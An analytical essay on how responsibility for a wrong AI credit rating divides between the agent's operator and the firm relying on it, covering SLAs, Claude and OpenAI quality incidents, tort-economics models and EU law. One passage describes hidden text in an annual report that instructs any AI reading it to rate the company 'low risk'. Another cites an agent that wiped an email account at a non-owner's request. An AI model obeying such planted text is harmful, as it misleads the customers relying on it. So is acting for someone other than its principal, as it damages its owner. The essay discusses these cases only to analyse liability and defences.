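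Under an SLA that covers only uptime and speed, a wrong rating does not count as a failure. Suppose the credit checker answers 10,000 requests in a month, each within two seconds, but 500 of the ratings are wrong because an update from the company register never loaded. The operator would still have met the SLA, even if the building firm paid 100,000 euros because of one of those wrong ratings.

Status pages can be just as uninformative. Eight minutes after posting the notice *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (27 October 2026), OpenAI had listed three affected interfaces and promised an update, but had not said what share of requests was affected or what had got worse. That is understandable so early in an investigation, but customers could not have worked out their own exposure from the availability figures on the same page either, because those figures combine all customer tiers, models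 and types of error.

Beheshti and colleagues want agreements for agents to cover factual accuracy, policy compliance and whether the agent pursued the goal it was given, as well as speed. They find no established way to measure these qualities when several agents work together.

### Faults that neither side could see

An operator can also miss a fault in its own service. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains how three overlapping bugs made the company's Claude models give worse answers in August and September 2025.

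| Bug | Period | Effect | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | From 5 August; fix began on 4 September and reached the last platform on 18 September | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted output | 25 August to 2 September | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code | Not given |
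| Compiler bug | From 25 or 26 August; Anthropic began undoing the change on 4 September | The software sometimes dropped the likeliest next word | Not given |

The routing error affected few requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers sent many more to the wrong ones. The worst hour was on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got several poor answers in a row while others got none.

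Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish these complaints from the usual grumbling, and it opened an investigation only when they persisted late in the month. Its own tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that would have shown what was wrong. Anthropic told customers about two of the bugs on 9 September, 35 days after the routing error began, in a status notice titled *Model output quality* (2025). The notice gave 4 September as the end of that error, although the fix had not yet reached every platform.

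Customers could see that some answers were poor, but not whether a particular answer came from a faulty server. Regular testing might not have helped them much. With 0.8% of questions misrouted, there was roughly a two-in-three chance that none of a customer's 50 test questions would reach a faulty server (0.992⁵⁰ ≈ 0.67), assuming each was routed independently. A misrouted question could also have received a good answer.

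Deliberate changes can have the same effect. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a second wave of complaints, in spring 2026, to three of them:

- On 4 March the company reduced the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code to make it faster. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March it began clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug made the software repeat this at every later turn, so Claude forgot why it was doing things. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
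- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made Claude's code worse. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic had told users about the reduced reasoning inside the product, but it too had trouble finding the causes of the complaints. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm from the instruction to be brief, and Anthropic found a 3% drop on one test only when it ran a broader set during the investigation. The company does not say what share of requests any of the three changes affected. Nolan (2026) reported the complaints in Fortune on 14 April, in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, nine days before the explanation came out.

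The 2026 changes affected Claude Code, another Anthropic product called Cowork, and a kit for building agents, but not the interface through which other companies' software calls the models directly. A credit company that had built its agent with the kit might therefore have produced worse ratings that spring, while a competitor that called the same model directly would have been unaffected. The operator should follow its supplier's notices and test its own service after each change, because it knows how its agent was built and the building firm would not.

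A model's name is not enough to identify a change. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT in August 2026, its programming tool Codex kept the July version under the same name (OpenAI, *GPT-5.6*, 2026). A useful notice from the credit company would therefore give the model's dated version and mention changes to the instructions, the data and the scoring method.

Complaints helped to uncover the faults in both years, but complaints alone are poor evidence of a fault. *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?*, an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, describes a study of more than 1.2 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. For the same pairs of unchanged models, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month because people had become harder to please. An operator needs a test that stays the same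 to tell a real decline from rising expectations.

### Measures for a credit-checking agent

The building firm and the credit company could agree on a short list of measures. The figures here are illustrative, because the right ones depend on the price of the service and how much money customers risk by relying on it.

| Measure | Sample commitment | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed failures | On 400 past cases, half of them suppliers that failed, the agent rates at most 10% of the failed ones "low risk" | Either party, or an independent tester |
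| False alarms | It rates at most 15% of the sound suppliers "high risk" | Either party, or an independent tester |
| Age of data | Every rating gives the date of the accounts, with a warning if they are over 12 months old | The customer, against the public register |
| Missing data | The agent replies "cannot rate" if it finds no accounts | The customer, with test requests |
| Notice before a version change | 14 days, with test results for the old and new versions | The customer sees the notice; only the operator knows of unannounced changes |
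| Time to report a fault | Two working days after staff confirm it | The operator, from its own records |
| Time to correct | Five working days to reissue the affected ratings | The customer, once it has the report |
| Availability | 99.5% of requests answered within 30 seconds | The customer |

The list has two error rates because a single one can mislead. If 2% of suppliers fail in a year, an agent that rates every supplier "low risk" will be right 98% of the time but miss every failure. Because failures are rare, the test set needs far more of them than a normal year would supply. With only ten failed suppliers in the set, misjudging one would change the measured rate of missed failures by ten percentage points.

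A language model tested on past cases may have read about a well-known bankruptcy during its training, and would then be remembering the answer instead of working it out. Using recent failures and accounts with the names removed reduces this problem. The parties should also keep some cases secret from the credit company's developers, who might otherwise adjust the agent until it passes this particular test.

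The tests have to run on the service customers use. Anthropic's routing error arose in live traffic, and the company has since promised to run its quality tests continuously on its production systems. The credit company could do the same by mixing test cases with ordinary requests all day.

The age of the data is easier to handle. The A2A specification includes an example of an extension that attaches sources to a result, with the date the agent consulted each one. A credit checker could use a similar extension to send the date of the accounts with the rating. The purchasing agent could then reject an outdated rating automatically.

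### Where the duty ends

Suppose the card describes a rating as an estimate of insolvency risk, and the building firm uses it to predict whether the supplier will deliver on time. If the supplier is solvent but delivers three months late, the credit company has nothing to answer for. The company would have something to answer for if the card's sample questions included "Will this supplier deliver on time?", because it would then have invited that use.

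The credit company also has more to answer for if the request reveals the mistake. It can't infer the customer's plans from a registration number alone. But if the purchasing agent writes that it needs to know whether the goods will arrive by March, it is asking for something the company does not offer. The company should reject the task or explain what the rating covers. Answering with a confident "low risk" would be a fault in the service, even if the rating was accurate.

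When the operator receives false data, its responsibility also depends on what it could have noticed. If the purchasing agent sends the wrong company's registration number, the credit company has done its job if it correctly rates the company with that number. If the agent sends a name and number that don't match, a simple search would show this, and the credit company should ask which company the customer means.

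The supplier may have falsified its accounts, in which case both the building firm and the credit company are victims. The credit company still has to show that it carried out the checks it advertised and that it had told customers it does not audit accounts. Its position would be much weaker if another customer had warned it about this supplier a month earlier and it had kept issuing the same rating.

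A company's annual report might contain hostile text, such as a line invisible to human readers that instructs any AI system to rate the company "low risk". If the credit checker obeys, the credit company must answer for the security failure, because it offers to read documents written by companies that want good ratings. It can't promise to catch every such trick, but it can test for the known ones, tell customers how far its protection goes, and correct the affected ratings as soon as it discovers one.

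## Why can neither party's duty replace the other's?

The building firm could also have prevented the loss caused by the hidden line in that annual report, by having an employee read the accounts before it paid. If the credit company had caught the line, the employee's check would have been unnecessary. Since either party's care can prevent the same loss, why should both have a duty? The case for two duties rests on four claims, each open to dispute: the parties control different things, know different things, answer to different people and can correct different faults.

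### What each party controls

The credit company controls how often a rating is wrong, and the building firm controls how much a wrong rating can cost. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) gives the example of a fraud-detection model that assigns a transaction a risk score of 0.72. The company using the model reviews only transactions that score 0.75 or higher, so this one goes through and turns out to be fraudulent. The score may have been too low, or the threshold may have been too high for that kind of transaction. A company that controls both can adjust either, but if a credit company produces the score and a building firm sets the threshold, each can adjust only the one it controls.

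Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, starts from a similar idea. In promise theory, which models cooperation between independent actors, nobody can promise something on someone else's behalf. The building firm can't promise that ratings will be accurate, and the credit company can't promise that the firm will spend its money sensibly.

Burgess then concludes that whoever receives an offer always makes the last choice, because they can refuse it or get the same thing from several suppliers. Burgess calls this the *Downstream Principle* and warns that attempts to push responsibility back to the supplier will end in frustration and conflict. The principle counts against having two duties. On this view, the building firm should answer for the whole 100,000 euros, because nothing forced it to accept the rating.

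The firm did have that choice, but it was of little use because the firm couldn't tell good ratings from bad ones. With only the words "low risk" to go on, it could either accept every rating or reject every rating. Burgess also makes exceptions for suppliers, who remain responsible for serious bugs and for failing to make their best effort to keep their advertised promises. Carelessness in making an offer can also shift the blame to them. These exceptions restore much of the credit company's duty.

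American agency law, which governs people who act for others, supports a narrower duty for the firm. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) explains that a principal is liable for harm caused by its own negligence in selecting, training or supervising an agent, and suggests a comparable rule for organisations that design, deploy and supervise AI agents. Such a rule would cover how the building firm chose and supervised its purchasing agent, but not how the credit company maintained its data.

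### What each party knows

The credit company knows how its ratings have turned out across all its customers, and the building firm knows what depends on this particular rating. But if the credit company published its error rates and test results, and the firm always stated the sum at stake, one party might be able to take on both duties.

Disclosure helps, but commercial secrecy limits what each side will tell the other. Learning a fact also does not give one party the other's ability to act on it. If the firm learned that last night's update from the company register had failed, it could hold back its payment, but it could not reload the data.

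A more awkward objection is that the two parties together may still know too little. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), an analysis of the EU's AI Act, describes responsibility, control and knowledge as so fragmented that no participant has a complete view of the risks. It argues that some of the necessary information exists only at the level of the whole market. For example, five credit checkers might all buy their data from one source, which neither the building firm nor its own credit checker would know. Giving each party a duty does not solve that problem, but neither would making one party answer for everything, which would also give the other less reason to share what it knows.

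### Whom each party answers to

Solozobov treats accountability as a relation among several groups, including operators, auditors, vendors, regulators and the people a decision affects. These groups want different explanations. The building firm's owners want to know why their managers paid the whole sum in advance. The credit company's other customers want to know whether the same fault affected their ratings, and have no interest in the building firm's payment policy.

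But a court may question both companies about the same loss. The missing materials delayed the shopkeeper's opening, and it makes no difference to the shopkeeper whether a bad database or a bad payment policy was the cause. This might suggest that the companies answer to separate audiences only because of how their offices are organised.

But each company would still have to explain its own conduct in court, because the building firm has no witness who can describe the credit company's last model update. Most faults never reach a court. In everyday business, different people have the power to impose consequences at each company, and Bovens's definition of accountability depends on that power. The building firm's owners can dismiss its finance director, but they can't dismiss the engineer who let the credit company's data go out of date.

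### What each party can correct

After the loss, the building firm can lower its payment limit or require a second source, and the credit company can replace the outdated data and reissue every rating that relied on it. Neither can make these changes for the other, but each has a cruder option. The firm can switch to another credit checker, as Burgess suggests for customers who have lost trust in a supplier, and the credit company can refuse customers who use its ratings recklessly.

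Competition might replace the operator's duty if enough customers left bad services. This is plausible for slow replies or frequent outages, which customers notice at once, but much less so for ratings, because a customer who makes only a few purchases a year can hardly judge their quality. A firm that leaves also protects only itself, and the credit company's remaining customers would still receive ratings based on the same outdated accounts.

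### Five versions of the same loss

The 100,000 euros can disappear in different ways, and a useful division of duties should give a sensible answer for each.

In one version, the credit company promised in its Agent Card to use accounts no more than 12 months old, but based the rating on accounts that were 26 months old. It must answer for breaking that promise, whatever the building firm did. The firm must still explain why one rating was enough for such a large advance. Whether the credit company should also pay for the loss depends on whether the old data caused it. If the newer accounts looked just as healthy, they would have produced the same rating, so the old data was a fault to correct but did not cause the loss.

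Suppose instead that *the building firm named the wrong company* by sending the registration number of another business with a similar name. Fresher data and a better model would not have prevented this loss. The firm can prevent a repeat by comparing the registration number in its request with the one on the supplier's invoice before it pays. *Liability for robots II* (Guerra, Parisi and Pi, 2021) gives a medical equivalent, in which a hospital uses a robot on the wrong patient.

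In another version, the credit company's service returned "low risk, confidence 55%", but the firm's purchasing agent read only the first two words. Guerra and colleagues count ignoring a robot's alerts as negligence by its user, and the same reasoning applies here. The credit company had disclosed the limits of its answer, provided that the figure was in the result itself and not just in a progress message. The firm was responsible for deciding whether 55% was enough for 100,000 euros.

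If *both failed*, each can truthfully say that the other could have prevented the loss. The credit company used old accounts but returned their date with the rating, and the purchasing agent paid without checking the date. Each party still has to answer in full for what it did, because the purchasing firm's carelessness doesn't change the fact that the credit company used old data. Only the financial loss needs to be divided, and under *comparative negligence*, a rule that many legal systems use, each careless party bears a share that grows with its carelessness.

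Finally, both parties may take care and the loss may still happen. Suppose the data was current and an employee had read the accounts, but a fire then destroyed the supplier's uninsured warehouse. Neither party was at fault or in breach, but someone still has to bear the loss. Unless a rule or contract moves it, the loss stays with the building firm because the money came from its account.

### Putting numbers on care

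Economists have studied this kind of problem for decades, usually with a driver and a pedestrian who can each help prevent an accident. Feldman and Frost's *A Simple Model of Efficient Tort Liability Rules* (1998) credits Brown's *Toward an Economic Theory of Liability* (1973) with the first formal economic model of accident liability. The same approach can be applied to the supplier example, using invented figures.

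Suppose an undetected wrong rating costs 100,000 euros. Without special care, the credit company gives a wrong rating on 10% of tasks. If it spends 1,000 euros per task on fresh data and testing, that falls to 2%. The building firm normally misses 80% of wrong ratings. If it spends 500 euros to have someone read the accounts, it misses 20%. The expected loss per task is the error rate, times the share of errors missed, times 100,000 euros.

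| Who takes care | Chance of an undetected error | Expected loss (euros) | Cost of care (euros) | Total (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% × 80% = 8% | 8,000 | 0 | 8,000 |
| Credit company only | 2% × 80% = 1.6% | 1,600 | 1,000 | 2,600 |
| Building firm only | 10% × 20% = 2% | 2,000 | 500 | 2,500 |
| Both | 2% × 20% = 0.4% | 400 | 1,500 | 1,900 |

Care by just one party achieves most of the possible reduction in total cost, but the total is lowest when both take care. Whether both do so depends on who bears the losses, assuming that each party chooses whatever is cheapest for itself and expects the other to do the same.

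If *the credit company pays for every loss*, the building firm gets its money back whatever happens, so it gains nothing by spending 500 euros on reading accounts. In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2005) gives the general result that victims who receive full compensation have no financial reason to be careful. The credit company does take care, and the total is 2,600 euros.

If the building firm bears every loss, the credit company saves 1,000 euros by doing nothing extra. The building firm reads the accounts, and the total is 2,500 euros.

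Splitting each loss 50/50 gives the same result. The building firm gains by reading the accounts whatever the credit company does. If the credit company is careful too, the expected loss falls from 2,000 to 400 euros. But the credit company would have to spend 1,000 euros on that care and would receive only half of the 1,600-euro saving, or 800 euros. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) analyses this free-rider problem, in which each team member bears the full cost of its own effort but shares the benefit with the others.

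Changing the percentages does not help. The credit company would have to bear at least 62.5% of each loss before care paid off (1,000 divided by 1,600). The building firm would have to bear at least 41.7%, because its care saves 1,200 euros when the credit company is already careful. Together these shares come to slightly more than 100%. If an undetected error cost more than 125,000 euros, though, even a 50/50 split would lead both to take care. Fixed splits do worse when parties can choose how much care to take, not just whether to take it, because each stops spending once its share of the saving from another euro of care is less than a euro.

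A rule based on breach avoids this. Under such a rule, the credit company pays the whole loss if it skipped its care, and the building firm bears it otherwise. The credit company would save 1,000 euros by skipping care but expect to pay 2,000 even with a careful customer, so it takes care. The building firm then knows that it will bear any remaining loss. Its expected cost is 900 euros if it reads the accounts (500 for the work and 400 in losses) and 1,600 if it doesn't, so it reads them. Both take care, and the total expected cost is 1,900 euros. The rule works because either party would bear the whole loss if it were the only one to skip its care.

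| Who bears the loss | Credit company | Building firm | Total per task (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the credit company | Takes care | Does not | 2,600 |
| Always the building firm | Does not | Takes care | 2,500 |
| Half each | Does not | Takes care | 2,500 |
| The credit company if it skipped its care, otherwise the building firm | Takes care | Takes care | 1,900 |
| The building firm if it skipped its care, otherwise the credit company | Takes care | Takes care | 1,900 |

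### Who should bear a loss that nobody's carelessness caused?

The last two rules in the table produce the same total but assign the loss differently in a case like the warehouse fire. When both parties have been careful, the building firm bears the remaining 400 euros of expected loss per task under one rule, and the credit company bears it under the other.

Guerra and colleagues favour *manufacturer residual liability*, under which careless users and victims pay for accidents they cause, and the manufacturer pays when neither was careless. In the supplier example, the manufacturer would be the credit company. This rule gives the manufacturer a reason to keep making its robots safer beyond what any court would require. Their model assumes that the user has some control over the robot, such as watching for its warnings. That assumption barely holds for a purchasing agent that pays without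 asking anyone, though the building firm still sets its spending limits.

Shavell points out that whichever party bears the remaining loss, the other will do too much of the risky activity, even if it does it carefully. If the credit company bore the loss, the building firm could make more and larger advance payments at no extra risk to itself. If the firm bore it, the credit company could sell ratings in countries where it had little data, as long as it followed the expected precautions. *Loss-sharing between Nonnegligent Parties* (Dari-Mattiacci, Lovat and Parisi, 2014) explores dividing this loss so that each party has some reason to limit its risky activity.

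In the supplier example, there is a good case for leaving it with the building firm, because the firm decides how much to pay in advance and the credit company may not know the sum. The case would be weaker for a service that knows how much is at stake and charges accordingly.

### What the model takes for granted

The most important assumption is that someone can find out whether a party took care. Suppose that when the credit company skips its care, the building firm can prove it only 40% of the time. Skipping would then cost the credit company 800 euros on average (40% of 2,000), less than the 1,000 euros it would spend on care. The breach rule would no longer give it a financial reason to take care, and the total would go back to 2,500 euros. With these figures, the rule works only if the building firm can prove a breach more than half the time.

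This is a serious weakness because, according to Beheshti and colleagues, there are no established quality measures. Good logs would help, and so would choosing the rule according to whose care is easier to observe. Shavell notes that courts must determine the right level of care for at least one party, but not necessarily for both. If the firm can easily show that an employee read the accounts, but the credit company's testing stays hidden, there is a practical argument for judging the firm's care and letting the credit company bear the rest.

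The model also assumes that the building firm's check is independent of the credit company's work. An employee who reads the same falsified accounts as the credit-checking agent will probably make the same mistake. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two AI agents that both correctly concluded that an email was fraudulent. But both had relied on the chat account that the sender claimed to have taken over, so their agreement only appeared to be a second check.

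The standard models make other, less worrying assumptions, which are that both parties know the figures, can pay what they owe, and care only about average costs. They also treat the parties as strangers. Companies with a contract could instead pay each other to be careful, but each would still need a way to check that the other had been.

Finally, with these figures it is worthwhile for both parties to take care, but that is not true of every task. Feldman and Frost study the opposite case, in which one party's precaution prevents every accident and a second precaution is wasted. In their example, an accident has an expected cost of 100 dollars. The victim could prevent it for 25 dollars and the injurer for 30, but an ordinary negligence rule leads the injurer to prevent it. The supplier model gives a similar result if reading the accounts catches 95% of errors instead of 80%. The total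 falls to 1,000 euros when only the building firm takes care, and rises to 1,600 when the credit company does too.

When the delegating party can check a result easily and almost perfectly, as with a formal mathematical proof, its checking can replace much of the remote operator's work on accuracy. It can't replace the rest of the operator's duty, because even a perfect check of the answer would not reveal that the operator had leaked the request to a competitor.

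### Does divided responsibility disappear?

Critics of divided duties fear that each party will do a little less because the other is also responsible, until nobody really answers for anything. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that responsibility for autonomous agents may become so diffuse that it has little effect, a concern it traces to Nissenbaum's work in 1996. Shapira and colleagues recorded a case that shows how this can happen. An agent reset an entire email account to protect a secret at the request of someone who was not its owner, but the secret could still be recovered. The researchers leave open whether the fault lay with the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who had not restricted access, the developers of the agent software or the company behind the language model.

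The same problem appears to exist inside companies. ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability* reports a 2025 survey by the software company Asana of 2,025 office workers in the United States and Britain. A third did not know whom to contact when a problem with AI arose.

Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa's *Least-Cost Avoidance* explains this fear in economic terms. If the law places a loss on whichever party could have prevented it more cheaply, but neither party knows the other's costs, neither can predict whom a court would hold liable. Care by either party also makes a loss less likely, so each benefits from the other's spending on prevention, and both spend too little.

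This argument is strong against a single duty that two parties share, such as "someone should check the supplier", but weaker against two different duties, each with a named holder. If the credit company has to keep its accounts less than 12 months old, it can't excuse a failure by saying that the building firm might have noticed. It also doesn't have to guess whom a court would hold responsible, because the duty was its own from the start. Tomašev and colleagues likewise expect clear roles to limit the diffusion of responsibility.

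Clear roles are not always enough. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) argues that once agents produce decisions faster than people can check them, nobody both authorises a decision and understands it, even when every procedure works as designed. If a clerk approves hundreds of payments by habit, everyone knows whom to blame, but nobody has really decided anything. The paper says better tools can only delay the point at which this happens. An organisation has to slow the flow of decisions, combine ownership of them, or accept that the system acts alone, along with the resulting liability.

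There are also failures that neither duty covers, such as when the two agents understand "low risk" differently although neither party was careless. The critics are right about these gaps, which are a reason to decide in advance who bears any resulting loss.

### Answering to the victim and dividing the loss

Making one party answer for everything would be simpler, and it appeals most to an outsider. Suppose the delay costs the shopkeeper 20,000 euros in lost trade and she has a legal claim. She can't tell whether the credit company used stale data or the purchasing agent ignored a warning, because the two companies have all the records. If she had to prove which of them was at fault, she might get nothing.

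*Acting with AI* (2026) accepts that liability without proof of fault serves victims better when evidence about what happened is truly unavailable. But it adds that missing evidence is not neutral if the company that built or ran the system also controlled the logging, because a company should not benefit from keeping poor records.

The shopkeeper's difficulty is a good reason to give her one party to claim against, but both parties can still have a duty, because whom she can claim from and who finally bears the loss are separate questions. Under *joint and several liability*, she could claim the full 20,000 euros from either company, which could then seek a contribution from the other. According to *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability*, a claim is worth at least as much to the victim under this rule as when each defendant owes only its own share, and generally more. If each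 company owed only half and the credit company went bankrupt, the shopkeeper would recover just 10,000 euros. Under joint and several liability, the building firm would owe her the full amount and bear the risk that the credit company could not contribute.

The division of liability between the two companies still matters after the shopkeeper has been paid. If victims always claimed from the building firm, and the firm could not recover any of the money from the credit company, the credit company would have no reason to spend 1,000 euros on care, just as in the model. It would have a reason if the firm could recover from it for breach. *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors* (Landes and Posner, 1980) examined cases in which two parties injure a third. According to Golding's summary in *Economic Efficiency of Liability Rules for Joint Torts With Uncertainty*, Landes and Posner found that several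 classes of liability rule promote efficiency in such cases.

Dividing the loss afterwards can lead to a second dispute, with its own lawyers and experts. In the model, the companies can afford this because careful parties suffer a loss on only 0.4% of tasks. Even if every loss led to a dispute costing 30,000 euros, the average would be 120 euros per task, much less than the 600 euros saved when both parties take care instead of only the building firm. If a typical loss were 2,000 euros instead of 100,000, a 30,000-euro dispute would make no sense, and the companies would do better to agree in advance on a fixed payment for each kind of failure.

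## How do regulators already divide the two?

The two companies can agree on payments between themselves, but statutes impose some duties on them that no contract can remove. In the EU, data protection law, financial outsourcing rules and the AI Act each divide duties between the organisation that uses a service and the one that supplies it. Lawmakers settled the main provisions of all three before agents began delegating work to other agents, so each fits only parts of the credit check well.

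### Data protection: who decides and who follows instructions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people. That excludes most of a company's accounts but includes a director's name and home address. If the supplier is a joiner who makes window frames and trades alone under her own name, nearly everything in her credit check is personal data.

Under Article 4 of the GDPR, a *controller* decides, alone or with others, the purposes and means of processing personal data, and a *processor* handles the data on a controller's behalf. Article 24 requires the controller to comply and to be able to demonstrate that it does. This is close to accountability in Bovens's sense because a regulator can question and fine the controller. Article 28 allows the controller to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees, under a written contract that binds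 them to its documented instructions. Processors also have their own duties, such as keeping data secure. Under Article 82, a processor owes compensation only if it broke its own duties or the controller's lawful instructions.

The building firm and the credit company are usually both controllers. A credit agency collects data before any customer asks for it, and decides for itself what to keep and how to score it, so it isn't acting as the firm's processor. The building firm is responsible for asking about the joiner and for how it uses the rating, while the credit company is responsible for the data and the score. The credit company would be a processor if the firm sent it the joiner's delivery record and had it calculate a score with the firm's own formula.

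A purchasing agent may call many outside services, and their roles will differ. The AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a guide from Spain's data protection authority, starts from the role each service would have if the firm did the same work without agents. Applied to the building firm, its cases come out like this:

| What the purchasing agent does | Role of the outside service |
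|---|---|
| Looks up the price of timber, without revealing which employee wants to know | None under data protection law |
| Has a technical standard translated by a service that saves the employee's past requests | Processor |
| Sends the joiner's letters to a translation service | Processor |
| Asks the credit company for its rating of the joiner | Separate controller |
| Runs as a hosted service that a software company provides to the firm | The software company is a processor |

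This works as long as each service does what its customer expects, but an agent that chooses its own means may not. Suppose the firm has another company's agent summarise the joiner's references, and the agent decides to search the web for her name and adds an old court case to the summary. EU guidance treats the choice of which data to process as an "essential" means, reserved for the controller, and the choice of software as a detail that a processor can settle. Under Article 28, a processor that breaks the GDPR by determining purposes and means counts as a controller for that processing. The company behind the summarising agent would therefore be responsible for the search as a controller.

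The rule ensures that somebody is responsible, but only once somebody has found out about the search. The two companies may also disagree about who made the choice. If the firm's instruction was "find out whether she is reliable", the other company can say that the firm left the method open. Writing "processor" into the contract would not settle this. According to Digital Policy Alert, the CNIL, France's data protection authority, adopted guidance in June 2025 that is based on who actually made the decisions and disregards contractual labels.

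Choosing a processor at run time causes a different problem. Before the firm sends the joiner's letters to a processor, it has to judge whether the processor offers sufficient guarantees and agree a contract with it. The contract can be electronic, so two agents could in principle exchange standard clauses within a second, but that wouldn't assess the processor's guarantees. The AEPD expects the controller to settle in advance which services its agent may reach, and to review their terms and compare alternatives. It also warns that an agent might give consent or enter into a contract just to get access to a service. A purchasing agent can meet these expectations if it picks from a list the firm has already checked, but can hardly do so if it picks freely from an open registry.

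### When the score is itself the decision

Under EU law, a company that supplies a credit score can be treated as making a decision about the person scored, even if its customer makes the final choice. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the EU held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if the agency's customer draws strongly on it when deciding whether to make a contract.

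Suppose the credit company rates the joiner "high risk" and the purchasing agent drops her at once. Article 22 may not apply, because losing one order may not be significant enough, but it probably would if a bank's agent refused her a loan for the same reason. The credit company's duties would then depend on how its customers use the rating, which it usually can't see. It would have to ask them whether a person reviews its ratings, or limit what they may do with them.

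CIANum's *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026), a joint note by France's council on AI and digital affairs and the CNIL, concludes from the SCHUFA ruling that human involvement must be real and must influence the final decision. A reviewer who approves everything would fail that test, as would the clerk who sees only two words and an approval button.

### What the data protection authorities say about agents

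None of the three authorities accepts an agent's autonomy as an excuse. The AEPD treats agents as a technical means of processing. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, the agent may carry out the operations, but the controller or processor that deploys it remains legally responsible for them. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, holds organisations responsible for the agentic AI they "develop, deploy or integrate". The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) quotes it as saying that "AI agency does not mean the removal of human, and therefore organisational, responsibility". CIANum says a controller must remain identifiable and able to ensure compliance.

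Regulators are less certain about which organisation is responsible for what. The ICO lists the split between controllers and processors along the supply chain among the new risks of agentic AI. CIANum describes the difficulty for someone in the joiner's position, who may not know which agent collected a wrong fact about her, where it is stored, whether another service received a copy, or which company has to correct it. CIANum would have the system show, for each task, the personal data it used, the agents and outside services involved, and the order of their exchanges. That would help her only if both companies' systems did it, because the building firm can't list services that it can't see the credit checker calling.

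The ICO is the regulator most inclined to place responsibility on suppliers. According to Inside Privacy's account of the ICO's January 2026 report, the regulator doubts that making end users responsible for governance will always work, and concludes that suppliers may have to build in controls before releasing a system. It also notes that agents increasingly communicate in ways people can't directly observe, and that nobody yet knows whether organisations can monitor them at scale. These are early views, and the ICO says its report is neither guidance nor a statement of regulatory expectations.

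CIANum expected the European Data Protection Board and the European Commission to issue guidelines by the end of 2026 on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together. It suggests that the Board follow them with recommendations specifically for agents.

### Finance: outsourcing the work but not the responsibility

The building firm answers to its owners for a bad advance payment, but a bank would also answer to a financial supervisor. Suppose the building firm's supplier applies for a loan, and the bank's agent asks the same credit company whether the supplier is financially sound. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, governs how banks, insurers and other financial firms manage technology risk, including the risk from their own suppliers.

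Article 28 of DORA lets the bank buy the service, but the bank must "at all times, remain fully responsible" for meeting its obligations under DORA and financial services law, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. EIOPA, the EU's supervisory authority for insurance and pensions, has confirmed that a financial firm cannot delegate these obligations. If the credit company's service fails, the bank still answers to its supervisor. It has to show that it examined the company before signing, kept the arrangement in its register of technology contracts, monitored the service and, if the service supported a critical or important function, had a plan for leaving.

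The bank is "fully responsible" to its supervisor, but the credit company still owes the bank whatever their contract promises. DORA dictates part of that contract. For critical or important functions, Article 30 requires it to include precise performance targets, notice of developments that could affect the service, and rights for the bank to inspect and audit the supplier. This is the clearest existing example of two duties side by side, because the bank keeps its own duty and the law also requires it to obtain enforceable promises about the supplier's.

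The model depends on the bank knowing its suppliers. An agent that picks a credit checker from a registry a second before using it leaves no time for an examination, a register entry or an audit clause. DORA may not even treat a single call as outsourcing, because it defines technology services as those supplied "on an ongoing basis". A daily data feed plainly qualifies. A bank that used a different credit checker for each loan could argue that none of them qualifies, although it would depend on outside agents just as much overall. A supervisor might well reject that argument, and the bank would still have to justify its lending under other rules. A cautious bank would therefore limit its agent to suppliers already under contract.

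### The AI Act: providers, deployers and suppliers of parts

The EU's AI Act comes closest to the division between responsibility for service behaviour and accountability for using a result. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system under its own authority in the course of its work. For systems that the act classes as high-risk, their main duties pair up, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows:

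| Matter | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday use | Run a quality system that sets out which managers and staff answer for what | Follow the instructions for use |
| Data | Keep the documentation that shows the system complies | Make sure its input is relevant and representative, as far as it controls the input |
| Human oversight | Indicate the oversight measures | Assign people with the competence, training and authority to carry them out |
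| Faults | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, and tell deployers | Monitor the system, stop using it if it appears to present a risk, and inform the provider |
| People affected | Supply information about the system | Tell people that the system helps to make decisions about them |

The high-risk list in Annex III includes systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals, except those for detecting fraud. It does not include credit checks on limited companies, so these duties would not apply to the original 100,000-euro payment, though they would apply to a system that rates the joiner. The act mainly deals with safety and people's rights, not losses between businesses.

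Even for the joiner, the duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Until the duties apply, the GDPR is the main EU law that protects the joiner from a careless rating.

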